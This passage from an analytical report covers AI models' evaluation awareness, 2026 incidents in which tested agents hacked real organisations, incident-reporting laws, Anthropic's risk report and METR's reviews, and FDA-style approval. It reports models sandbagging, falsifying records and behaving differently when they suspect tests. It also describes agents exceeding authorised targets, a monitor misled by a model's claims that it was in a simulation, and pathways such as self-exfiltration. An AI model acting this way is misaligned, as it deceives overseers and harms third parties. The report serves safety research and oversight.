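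Steering can also damage a model. At high strengths, one of the models Heidari and colleagues steered returned empty answers. Researchers can steer along random directions at equal strength to check whether any disturbance would have the same effect. But this control does not show that the original direction represents only tests. A model that is less alert to fake or suspicious content may also be worse at noticing a dishonest user. It might then help with misuse because it missed the warning signs, rather than because its earlier good behavior was for the testers' benefit. The small effect on deception and power-seeking fits this explanation, since those behaviors do not depend on spotting a dishonest user.

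### Evidence that awareness changes little

Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) edited the reasoning of eight open-weight models on four sets of 500 items, covering harmful requests, tempting misbehavior, moral dilemmas and political opinions. About a third of the way through the model's reasoning, they inserted a sentence about being in a test, then let the model finish. In a control group, they inserted a sentence that was also about the model's own thinking but did not mention tests.

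The answers hardly changed, with an effect size of at most 0.06 on a scale where 0.1 counts as small. Removing the models' own remarks about tests had an effect of at most 0.12. Answers differed by at most 3.7 percentage points between runs in which a model made such a remark on its own and runs in which it did not. A sentence inserted at the very beginning had more influence, moving political answers 11 points toward not taking a side. The models seem to settle on an answer early, so a later remark about a test often doesn't affect it.

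This is good evidence that a high rate of such remarks does not by itself invalidate a test. It is weaker evidence about awareness in general, because the models gave few harmful answers to begin with, which left little room for improvement, and because removing a remark may leave the awareness in place. Montoya, Haskins and Adams showed in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* that this can happen. They trained two models to use a harmless coding habit more often in tests than in real use. After they removed every detected remark about tests from the reasoning, one model still used the habit 7 percentage points more often in tests, and the other 65 points more often.

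A study by Goodfire, an interpretability company, and the UK AI Security Institute reached a different conclusion from models' remarks alone. According to ram bharadwaj's account, it found that newer open-weight models mention tests more often and that this inflates their measured safety. Knecht and colleagues object that the study's causal evidence came from one model on one set of prompts. In their own averages, too, a single model, Qwen3-32B, accounts for most of the change on harmful requests.

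The newest models may respond more strongly to being told that they are being tested. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable models a programming task that was easy to cheat on. In one of two conditions, the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. This line reduced cheating from 34% of runs to 7% for Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1. The experiment covers one task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. But the method is simple and needs no access to the model's internals.

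### Worse behavior in suspected tests

Suspecting a test can make a model behave better or worse. In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) describe a case in which a model refused a harmful request, then complied after they steered it toward awareness that it was being tested. In other cases, models carried out harmful tasks because, according to their reasoning, the situation was only hypothetical. Steering a model away from awareness could also turn a refusal into compliance.

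The kind of test a model suspects may explain some of this. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports that Qwen3-32B complied with harmful requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated them as a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it treated them as a test of its limits. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) argues that some models misbehave in experiments to play along with what the researchers seem to want. If so, a test could make a model look more dangerous than it is.

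In March 2026 Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya reported on OpenAI's research blog that awareness of being tested accompanied both good and bad behavior in the company's o3 model. They studied what they call metagaming, or reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor a task. In one test, the model learned that a high score would prevent its release. Metagaming rose from 23.5% of samples at the end of capabilities training to 54.5% in the released version, and misbehavior, here mainly deliberate underperformance, rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

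### How training can raise awareness

Developers often train models to behave well by putting them in invented scenarios and rewarding good behavior. A model can earn the reward by behaving well everywhere or whenever a scenario looks invented. Training strengthens both tendencies, as it does with the automatic checks on AI-written code. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Sonnet 4.5's stated awareness of being tested rose from 20% to 80% over its training.

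Models also learn to recognize tests from sources other than test-like safety scenarios. The share of o3's samples that remarked on alignment tests rose from 2% to 20.6% during training for capabilities, before any safety training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya think reasoning about how a task will be graded helps models earn many kinds of reward. Heidari and colleagues found that two open-weight models could separate tests from real conversations to some extent before developers trained them to follow instructions, and that this training made the separation clearer.

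Developers could penalize a model for mentioning tests, but this may only teach it to stop mentioning them. In a test that pressured o3 to falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples at the end of capabilities training to 2.7% at release, and misbehavior fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to act well for the right reasons or to leave its reasoning about the test unwritten.

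### More realistic tests

Some tests are so easy to recognize that their results are hard to use. Anthropic did not report full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios involving blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime, because the model had often recognized the tests and all of them were variations on three stories (quoted in Willison, 2025). Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model remarked on the tests so often.

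Adding realistic detail to a test may not be enough to keep a model from recognizing it. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that awareness of being tested depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the surroundings were. In its experiments, this awareness disappeared when researchers removed instructions that prompted the model to reflect on its own situation.

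In 2025 Marcus Williams and colleagues at OpenAI proposed another approach, which is to take real conversations, delete the last answer and have a new model write it again. The rest of the conversation is genuine, except that another model wrote the earlier answers. Li and colleagues found that the identity of the original model still clearly influenced how test-like a conversation seemed, even when they replaced the last nine messages.

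OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Such tasks probably give a model little reason to suspect a test. In the earlier OpenAI study, reviewers confirmed metagaming in only about 0.03% of answers sampled from ChatGPT traffic. But replayed work contains only the temptations that arise in ordinary work, so testers who want to know what a model would do with a rare chance to escape supervision usually have to invent one.

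### How much a recognized test can hide

A short calculation shows when awareness becomes a serious problem. Suppose that a model misbehaves at rate q in tests it does not recognize, never misbehaves in tests it does recognize, and recognizes a share r of them. Testers will then observe a rate of

q(1 − r)

If a model recognizes 43% of the tests and never misbehaves in those, the observed rate of misbehavior is 57% of the true rate, so the tests understate the danger by less than a factor of two. If it recognizes 99%, they understate it by a factor of 100. Recognition also makes a clean record weaker evidence. After 1,000 tests without misbehavior, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 0.3% on the true rate. If the model recognized 43% of the tests, only 570 are informative and the bound rises to about 0.5%. If it recognized 99%, only ten are informative and the exact bound is about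 26%.

This makes the average rate of recognition less important than the rate in the scenarios that matter most. Scenarios about blackmail or escape from supervision are dramatic, rare in real use and easy to recognize as invented, so r may be close to 1 for them even if it is moderate overall. Adding variations of the same scenario does not help, because a model that recognizes one will probably recognize the others.

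The formula also helps interpret a result for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI reports that in a new test of whether models go beyond their authorized target when a task is difficult or impossible, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none. If Astra were no better than Sol and had recognized 41% of these tests, the share that Apollo found elsewhere, it would still have gone beyond its target in about 28% of cases. Either Astra behaves better in this kind of situation or it recognized nearly every test. OpenAI acknowledges in its system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

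The experiments support the claim that alignment tests can overstate or understate a model's alignment, sometimes by a wide margin. They do not show that any leading model is hiding a harmful goal from testers. Developers could reduce this uncertainty by reporting how much test awareness changes behavior, as well as how often it occurs. cheema criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of this effect for Mythos 5.2, even though the company's own scoring found that awareness had influenced a choice in 43% of the transcripts.

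## Incidents with deployed and tested AI systems

Regulators learn about a drug's rare harms from reports of adverse events, and incident reports can similarly reveal behavior in AI models that testers had not thought of. Several of the serious incidents of 2026 happened while developers were still testing a model. The organizations affected, unlike the volunteers in a drug trial, had not agreed to take part.

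KQED reported that in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to KQED, Hugging Face stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own tests.

### Anthropic's search for similar cases

The news led Anthropic to begin reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs on 23 July, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude gained unauthorized access to the systems of real organizations. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organizations, and neither had noticed the access.

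All the incidents happened during exercises where a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden text. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but an outside company's test environment had a live connection by mistake. The table includes a fourth incident, which Anthropic found later.

| Model | What it did | Response to signs that the target was real |
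|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took data from a real company that shared a name with the fictional target | Recognized the company as real, assumed it was part of the exercise and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed | Kept stating that everything was simulated |
| An internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |
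| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Not yet studied in depth |

The first search missed the Opus 4.6 case because it overlooked a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found these transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator. The incident had happened in January and gone unnoticed for about seven months.

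Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to cybersecurity. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, then had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts the scan flagged. This search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

The search found all four known cases, which is reassuring, but four is a small number. If a search catches each case with probability s, it catches all four with probability s⁴, which is about 6% when s is one half. The result is therefore only slight evidence against the search missing half of all such cases. The four incidents were also alike, and Anthropic knew about them when it designed the search. The first scan would have missed any harmful act that left no sign of internet access in the transcript.

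An AI reviewer can also be misled by what it reads. Anthropic tested one of its monitors, which uses a Claude model, on the Mythos 5 transcript. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated. When Anthropic removed this reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August. Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions online during the institute's testing, this time with internet access that the testers had deliberately given it. In an initial scan of its own evaluations, METR (2026) found no evidence that agents had hacked outsiders.

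An average failure rate calculated from these searches would be misleading, because a model can have a tiny average failure rate and still fail most of the time in a rare situation. The four incidents involved seven runs, or about one in 69 million of the transcripts in the wider search. But few of those transcripts can have combined an order to hack, an open internet connection and a task with no permitted solution. When Anthropic recreated such conditions in a simulation, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into an outsider's system, in 82% of runs. Anthropic warns that this figure is probably too high, because an AI auditor was trying to provoke such actions.

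### What the tests had missed

Anthropic's audits had never included a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. But its earlier system cards had described milder forms of the two faults it found in these incidents: recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies what it is doing. As with TGN1412, the developer had some relevant evidence beforehand but did not expect such severe results.

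Anthropic had also trained two versions of Mythos 5. Only the first was trained on tasks that it could not legitimately complete, with a reward for accepting failure. The second did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was too small to distinguish from the usual variation between training runs. Employees found the second version much more usable, so Anthropic chose it. The company now considers this a mistake that probably contributed to the model's misalignment.

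The first account of an incident can also be wrong. In July, Anthropic said the cases were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, partly because Claude had described its targets as simulated. In September, it said it should not have based such strong claims about Claude's beliefs on Claude's own statements.

In *OpenAI-HuggingFace*, Slocum, Palan and colleagues (2026) identified four kinds of behavior that contributed to the Hugging Face incident and found that standard alignment tests did not measure most of them. Testers have to think of a behavior before they can test for it, and Slocum and colleagues knew what to look for only because the incident had already happened.

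They then gave an AI auditor a general description of each behavior. The auditor invented scenarios and tried to provoke the behavior in another model. It eventually succeeded with all four, but the rarest one accounted for most of the computing cost. If each attempt succeeds with probability e, the number of attempts needed for an 80% chance of at least one success is about

1.6 / e

That is 16 attempts for a behavior that appears one time in ten, and 1,600 for one that appears one time in 1,000. When the auditors could build on the results of earlier attempts, the computation needed for the rarest behavior fell by a factor of 2.2. More computation helps testers find behaviors that they can describe, but Slocum and colleagues did not address how to think of those behaviors in the first place. For now, developers learn of some behaviors only from incidents. They can then test later models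 for them, as Anthropic has begun to do.

### Reporting duties

Several governments now require developers to report serious incidents. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) imposes this duty in California, and New York's RAISE Act imposes a similar one from 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act also requires reporting, and a voluntary code of practice sets deadlines, which the Future of Life Institute (2025) summarizes.

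| Rule | Who must report | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers, with annual revenue above $500 million | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, normally those trained with more than 10^25 operations | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |

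Developers that follow the EU code must also send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

California's deadlines run from the day a developer discovers an incident, so even if the law had covered Anthropic's January case, the 15-day period would have started only in August.

The law did not cover that case, because its definition of a "critical safety incident" is narrow. It includes four kinds of event:

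- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk results in harm. The law defines such a risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such behavior.

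At a hearing in August, a state official said that the OpenAI incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The incidents that Anthropic and Meta disclosed did not meet it either. The public learned of all these cases because the companies or a victim chose to disclose them.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that New York and Illinois use the same definition. They object that a developer may need to investigate an incident thoroughly before it can tell whether a model was deceptive or the risk had risen, which is the kind of information reports are meant to reveal. California's emergency office answers that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. A broader duty would produce many unimportant reports. Arnold and Llerena suggest requesting brief reports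 on a wide range of incidents and reserving heavier duties for the worst. OpenAI also wants California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

### Comparison with drug reporting

Drug companies must report serious, unexpected events without first proving that the drug caused them. Doctors and patients can report their suspicions too. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes a portal through which the public can report AI incidents in California. But a patient who falls ill usually knows which drugs they have taken, while an organization hacked by an AI agent may not know that it was hacked, let alone which model did it.

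SB 53 also doesn't require developers to report how much people use their models, and without that number, a count of incidents is hard to interpret. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) cites the AI Incident Database, which recorded 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than the year before. If use of AI doubled in that time, incidents per use fell by 22%. More press coverage could also have raised the count. AI developers could provide much better usage figures than the prescription records that drug researchers use, because they can count every conversation on their own servers.

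From 2027, California will publish an anonymized yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed. The individual reports are exempt from public records requests, so outside researchers will not be able to search them for patterns as they can with the FDA's database.

The FDA can force a dangerous drug off the market. Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation, but the law lets nobody order a model's withdrawal. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a developer that refuses. In the United States, such decisions have mostly been up to the companies. In August, for example, OpenAI paused some internal work on its Astra model until it had stronger security controls, Fortune (2026) reported.

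### Recall, new versions and logs

A developer can release a model to very many people on the same day. Suppose users have a billion conversations a day with a new model, and the model causes some harm in one conversation in 10 million. There will be about 100 cases on the first day. If the developer recognizes one case in ten, it will know of ten by the end of that day and can act. If it recognizes only one in 1,000, it will need 100 days to find ten, and by then there will have been 10,000 cases. Releasing the model in stages would reduce the number of cases in both scenarios.

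All copies of a model have the same weights, so they share the same faults. In the Opus 4.7 incident, the model attacked the same company in all four separate runs of the exercise. By contrast, a drug that harms one patient may be harmless to another, because patients differ.

Official action on a drug's safety often comes years after approval, but developers replace most AI models sooner than that. Evidence about one model may be a poor guide to the next. In Anthropic's simulated exercise, severely harmful actions occurred in 39% of runs with Opus 4.8, 82% with Mythos 5 and 12% with Sonnet 5.

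If a model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can withdraw it from everyone at once, whereas a drug recall leaves tablets in people's homes. Withdrawing the model stops new harm but does not reverse what it has already done. The public software registry removed Mythos 5's malicious package in less than an hour. By then 15 systems had installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

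Nobody can recall a model whose weights are public. The developer can publish a corrected version, but people may keep using the old one and remove its safeguards. Releasing such a model is therefore close to irreversible, and evidence gathered afterward can help prevent harm only from later models. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that "countless" models with public weights are already free to download.

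Logs give AI developers a major advantage over drug regulators. Anthropic could restart its models from any point in a transcript and change what they saw, whereas doctors cannot go back and treat the same patient differently. When Anthropic gave Mythos 5 stronger evidence that its surroundings were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but acted much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal research model had stopped by itself in the original incident but continued the attack in most reruns, so a report of the original incident alone would have made it look safer than it was.

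Monitors can also check a model's actions as they happen and block them. Anthropic found that the cybersecurity filters on its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, but Anthropic had switched them off for the tests. A more general filter would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions but only 7% of the internal research model's, perhaps because the research model's attack looked like an ordinary exercise.

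Logs are useful only if someone keeps them and can access them. Developers normally have none for open-weight models that run on other people's computers. Some business customers also require a developer to delete their data immediately. According to *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026), Anthropic has introduced a system for these customers that checks for misuse automatically without retaining the data. Such a system can catch misuse it already recognizes, but if the company later learns of a new kind of failure, it cannot search those conversations for earlier cases.

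## Risk reports, outside reviews and proposals for AI approval

Somebody has to argue from tests, incident reports and logs to a verdict. In several industries the operator has to write this argument down as a safety case, like the one Waymo prepares before it releases new software. A safety case starts with one broad claim, for example that an oil platform is safe to run with a crew of 200. The writers break this claim into narrower ones until each depends on a test, a calculation or an assumption that a reader can check.

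Britain began to require safety cases from offshore operators after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The approach suits unusual systems because operators can choose the argument that fits. This freedom also makes it easy to argue for what everyone already believes. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a type of aircraft with a recent safety case, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the safety case had become a paperwork exercise. The people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying.

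### The misalignment argument of August 2026

AI developers have started to write similar documents. One part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses the risk that a model with wide access inside an organization will tamper with the organization's systems or decisions in ways that could contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic lists eight ways this could happen. For example, a model could hold back effort on safety research, hide a weakness in code for a later model to exploit, copy its own weights to outside computers or skew a government's decisions. The assessment covers Anthropic's models as of 15 July, mainly Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" that was slightly more capable overall.

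Anthropic divides misalignment into three kinds. Known misalignment is what its staff have seen or have reason to expect. Unknown pervasive misalignment would affect a model's behavior across a wide range of inputs, so it should appear in training or testing. Unknown context-dependent misalignment would appear only under conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. For each kind, the risk is a product:

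risk = probability that it exists × harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Anthropic then makes eight claims to show that the total is small.

| Claim | Main support |
|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Limited capability: models do badly in tests of hidden reasoning and disguised actions |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Behavior: the misconduct seen so far mostly served the task at hand |
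| 3. Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Earlier models, knowledge of the training process and alignment tests |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment is low | Similar evidence, held with less confidence, plus limited capability |
| 5. Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophic harm from known and context-dependent misalignment | Safeguards, mainly monitoring |
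| 6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | Safeguards, together with Claim 1 |
| 7. The eight pathways cover enough of the danger | Expert judgment |
| 8. Risk from misalignment that somebody planted is low | The difficulty of hiding it and the lack of people with a motive |

Covert capabilities are a model's abilities to deliberately undermine the oversight that Anthropic relies on. Most of the other claims depend on Claim 1, because a clean record is good evidence only if a misaligned model would have been unable to hide. Suppose an assessor starts with a 10% chance that a model has a severe, pervasive misalignment, and that an audit would expose such a model with probability d. After a clean audit, the chance is

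0.1(1 − d) / (0.1(1 − d) + 0.9)

If d is 90%, the chance falls to about 1%. If the model can hide well enough to reduce d to 10%, the chance falls only to about 9%.

The evidence for Claim 1 is behavioral, so a model with strong covert capabilities might recognize the tests for them and do badly on purpose. Anthropic lists this kind of error among the limitations of its argument. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a critique, accepts that Claim 1 is probably true for now but expects it to become less so. Mowshowitz also thinks that evaluation awareness undermines the alignment tests more than Anthropic acknowledges, especially if a model is dangerous.

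Claim 5 depends on repetition. Anthropic argues that a model would need many attempts to cause a catastrophe, that many of them would happen under monitoring, and that its staff would notice at least one. If a monitor catches each attempt with probability c, independently, it misses all n attempts with probability

(1 − c)^n

With 20 attempts and a catch rate of 50%, the chance that none is caught is about one in a million. With a catch rate of 1%, it is 82%. In the malicious package incident, one of Anthropic's monitors flagged Mythos 5's actions roughly 50% of the time without the model's written reasoning and roughly 1% of the time with it. Attempts are also unlikely to be independent, since a monitor that accepts a false explanation once will probably accept it again. Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic would notice, given that it overlooked the accidental internet access in its cybersecurity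 tests.

Claim 7 has the least support. Anthropic's experts came up with the eight pathways by trying to think of the ways a model could cause a catastrophe. Mowshowitz objects that defenses designed for eight known dangers are weak evidence of how the company would cope with a ninth.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026 rated this type of risk "very low but not negligible". In August, Anthropic raised the rating to "low". It cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). According to Mowshowitz, the company thought its claims still supported "very low" for the pathways it had analyzed, but raised the rating one step because it had become less certain. Anthropic thus kept the structure of its argument but lost some confidence in it. That seems right, because the incidents were evidence that its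 audits could miss serious misconduct.

### METR's agreement and its reasons

On 20 October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave the independent evaluator METR's view of the argument. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, more because the models' capabilities were limited than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there was one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

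Arguing that an AI model is safe because its capabilities are limited is like approving a drug because the dose is too small to do harm. The reason can be a good one, but it gives no information about a larger dose. In 2025 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks requiring more than tens of minutes of autonomous work. METR agreed at the time that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, partly because of the model's limited capabilities, although it thought that Opus 4 could be doing "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the tests would not expose. By February 2026, Anthropic described Opus 4.6 as highly capable, if not fully reliable, at many tasks that would take a human specialist hours. As capabilities improve, the argument from limited capability weakens, and the case for safety has to rely more on safeguards or alignment.

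The October reviewers also had limited access. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the Risk Report and called their review "relatively lightweight". They could judge whether the evidence supported the conclusion, but had to take much of the evidence on trust. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

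METR (2026) had reached a similar conclusion in May about the February report's section on automated research, agreeing that the risk was very low but judging Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish it. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR was persuaded mostly by later evidence, including its own tests of the model. In November, METR reviewed the equivalent section of the August report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

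### Opaque judgment

A reader who cannot see the evidence has to trust METR's judgment instead of Anthropic's. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), which Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote in a personal capacity, argues that such trust is a poor basis for safety standards. According to Cotra, AI companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove, and there is no settled method for measuring that risk. Cotra concludes that it is too early for outsiders to concentrate on auditing safety cases, and that they should instead produce evidence, as scientists do, and publish as much of it as they can.

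Cotra gives three reasons for publishing. Companies mostly learn about each other's safety methods from public documents, because sharing details privately with competitors is difficult. Scientists outside the industry could contribute, and they have less to gain from moving fast. Readers could also tell good evaluators from those who are just friendly to the company. They would still have to trust that evaluators were not lying, but they could judge the difficult questions themselves.

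Evaluators who get deeper access may be able to publish less of what they see. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like" access for a METR team. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic kept the right to require some redactions. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR could state its overall conclusions freely and say where they depended on redacted material. It had seen far more for this assessment than for its October review, which it published in full but based on only one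 document.

### The dispute over METR's independence

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares evaluators embedded in AI companies with the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) rejects the comparison and answers its title's question "No." Bank supervisors have legal powers, whereas Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. METR has about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees.

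Gyges also questions METR's finances. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models for research, which can be worth a lot. It received $10 million through a program at the RAND Corporation. According to Gyges, that program got its money from Coefficient Giving, a funder whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects the donors expected the money to reach METR but concedes there is no proof.

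Under Anthropic's own criteria for independence, evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially. By that standard, METR is more independent than the laboratories that evaluate security products, because manufacturers choose and pay those laboratories.

METR's record does not show whether it is a friendly reviewer or a strict one. In all four reviews, from 2025 to November 2026, it accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was low or very low. A friendly reviewer might do that, but so would a strict one if the risk really was low. METR also published criticisms that a friendly reviewer would probably have softened. Gyges's points about staffing and revocable access are stronger because they would apply to any voluntary evaluator, however honest. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in the company's governance, had the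 authority to request an outside review of the August report but had not done so, according to Mowshowitz.

### London's argument from medicine

Perhaps a regulator could approve a model on test results alone. The best-known argument for this comes from medicine. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London compares opaque AI with drugs such as lithium, and argues that doctors can use both without knowing how they work. In its strongest form, the argument runs roughly like this:

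1. A doctor's first duty is to help patients, so doctors should judge a tool mainly by its results.
2. Theories about the causes of disease are often incomplete or wrong, so a plausible explanation is weak evidence that a decision is correct.
3. Researchers can measure a tool's accuracy without knowing how it works.
4. The most accurate tools are sometimes opaque, so insisting on an explanation can harm patients.
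5. Doctors may therefore use an opaque tool if tests have shown that it is accurate enough for its task.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial strongly supports the second premise, because cardiologists had a good explanation for why the drugs should save patients, but the drugs killed patients instead. The first two premises apply to many technologies besides diagnosis. The fourth may be even stronger for general-purpose models, because nobody has a transparent alternative that can do the same work.

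The third premise is mainly about narrow diagnostic tools. A program that looks for cancer in mammograms, for example, gives one kind of answer, and biopsies and later scans show whether that answer was right. If the program is right on 95% of 10,000 scans from typical patients, its true accuracy for such patients is very likely within half a percentage point of 95%. There is no reason to expect the program to read a scan differently during a test, and a doctor decides what to do with the result.

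A general-purpose model has no single task on which to measure accuracy. Hospitals can still apply London's argument to one use at a time, for example by testing how well a model summarizes discharge notes. But accurate summaries do not show what the same model will do as an agent with access to the hospital's records. The kind of misalignment Anthropic worries about could affect any task, and no test equivalent to a biopsy can show afterward that a model had no harmful goal.

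### An FDA for AI

Several researchers have examined whether governments should approve AI models as they approve drugs. The most detailed analysis is *An FDA for AI?* (2024), by Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell. It defines approval regulation as a system in which companies must run a minimum set of experiments and the government bases its licensing decision at least partly on the results. Such a system can work well when companies would otherwise have little reason to test carefully because a bad result may lose them a market.

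Carpenter and Ezell identify four ways in which advanced AI fits this model badly:

- It is hard to define the product. A tablet contains a fixed molecule, while developers and customers can give an AI model new instructions, tools or training, and a regulator would have to decide which changes require a new approval.
- Nobody knows the full range of possible harms. A trial needs a named outcome to count, such as deaths.
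- The harm can spread. Drug regulators mostly weigh benefits and harms to the same patient, but an AI model can harm people who never use it.
- Many parties share control. One company may train a model, another adapt it and a third run it.

They think a simple copy of the FDA would suit AI poorly, but that better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could help governments design a more suitable approval process.

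The AI Now Institute, a research group that is often critical of the industry, drew more encouraging conclusions in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024). It emphasizes that a regulator has the most influence before a product reaches the market, when a company still needs permission to sell it. It also credits the FDA with generating new information, because companies must run trials before they can sell a drug. The FDA requires evidence that a drug is effective as well as safe, whereas AI developers seldom have to prove that their products do what they advertise.

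In Congress, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). It is one of three major proposals that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Another, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, which would address Gyges's complaint that Anthropic can send METR away. None of the three had become law by 4 December 2026.

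A requirement that applies only at release would come too late for some of the risks in Anthropic's report. Most of the eight pathways concern models used inside the company, and Anthropic planned to use Model 2 internally without releasing it. The incidents with Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 happened during testing. American drug law has an earlier checkpoint, since a company must submit its preclinical evidence to the FDA before it gives a new drug to the first volunteer. The equivalent for AI would be a review before a developer lets a new model work on the developer's own systems or use the internet.

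Any such regulator would also need a method of testing. British researchers had already published a landmark randomized trial, of streptomycin for tuberculosis, 14 years before Congress required evidence that drugs work. Cotra sees no comparable method of testing for misalignment, and a government office would face the same problem as METR, though it would have better access and the power to refuse approval. If it required tests that cannot detect misalignment, its approval could mean very little, as with some certified security products.

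Supporters of approval can reply that legal requirements improve the evidence. After the 1962 law, the FDA reviewed about 3,400 products that it had approved on safety alone, and by 1984 it had found more than 1,000 of them ineffective. Companies had sold many of those products for years without careful trials, even though the method for running such trials existed. This reply is persuasive for properties that developers could measure now but don't, such as how often their monitors miss a planted attack. It is less persuasive for a model's goals, because measuring them would require a discovery that no law can guarantee.

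### What a look inside should count for

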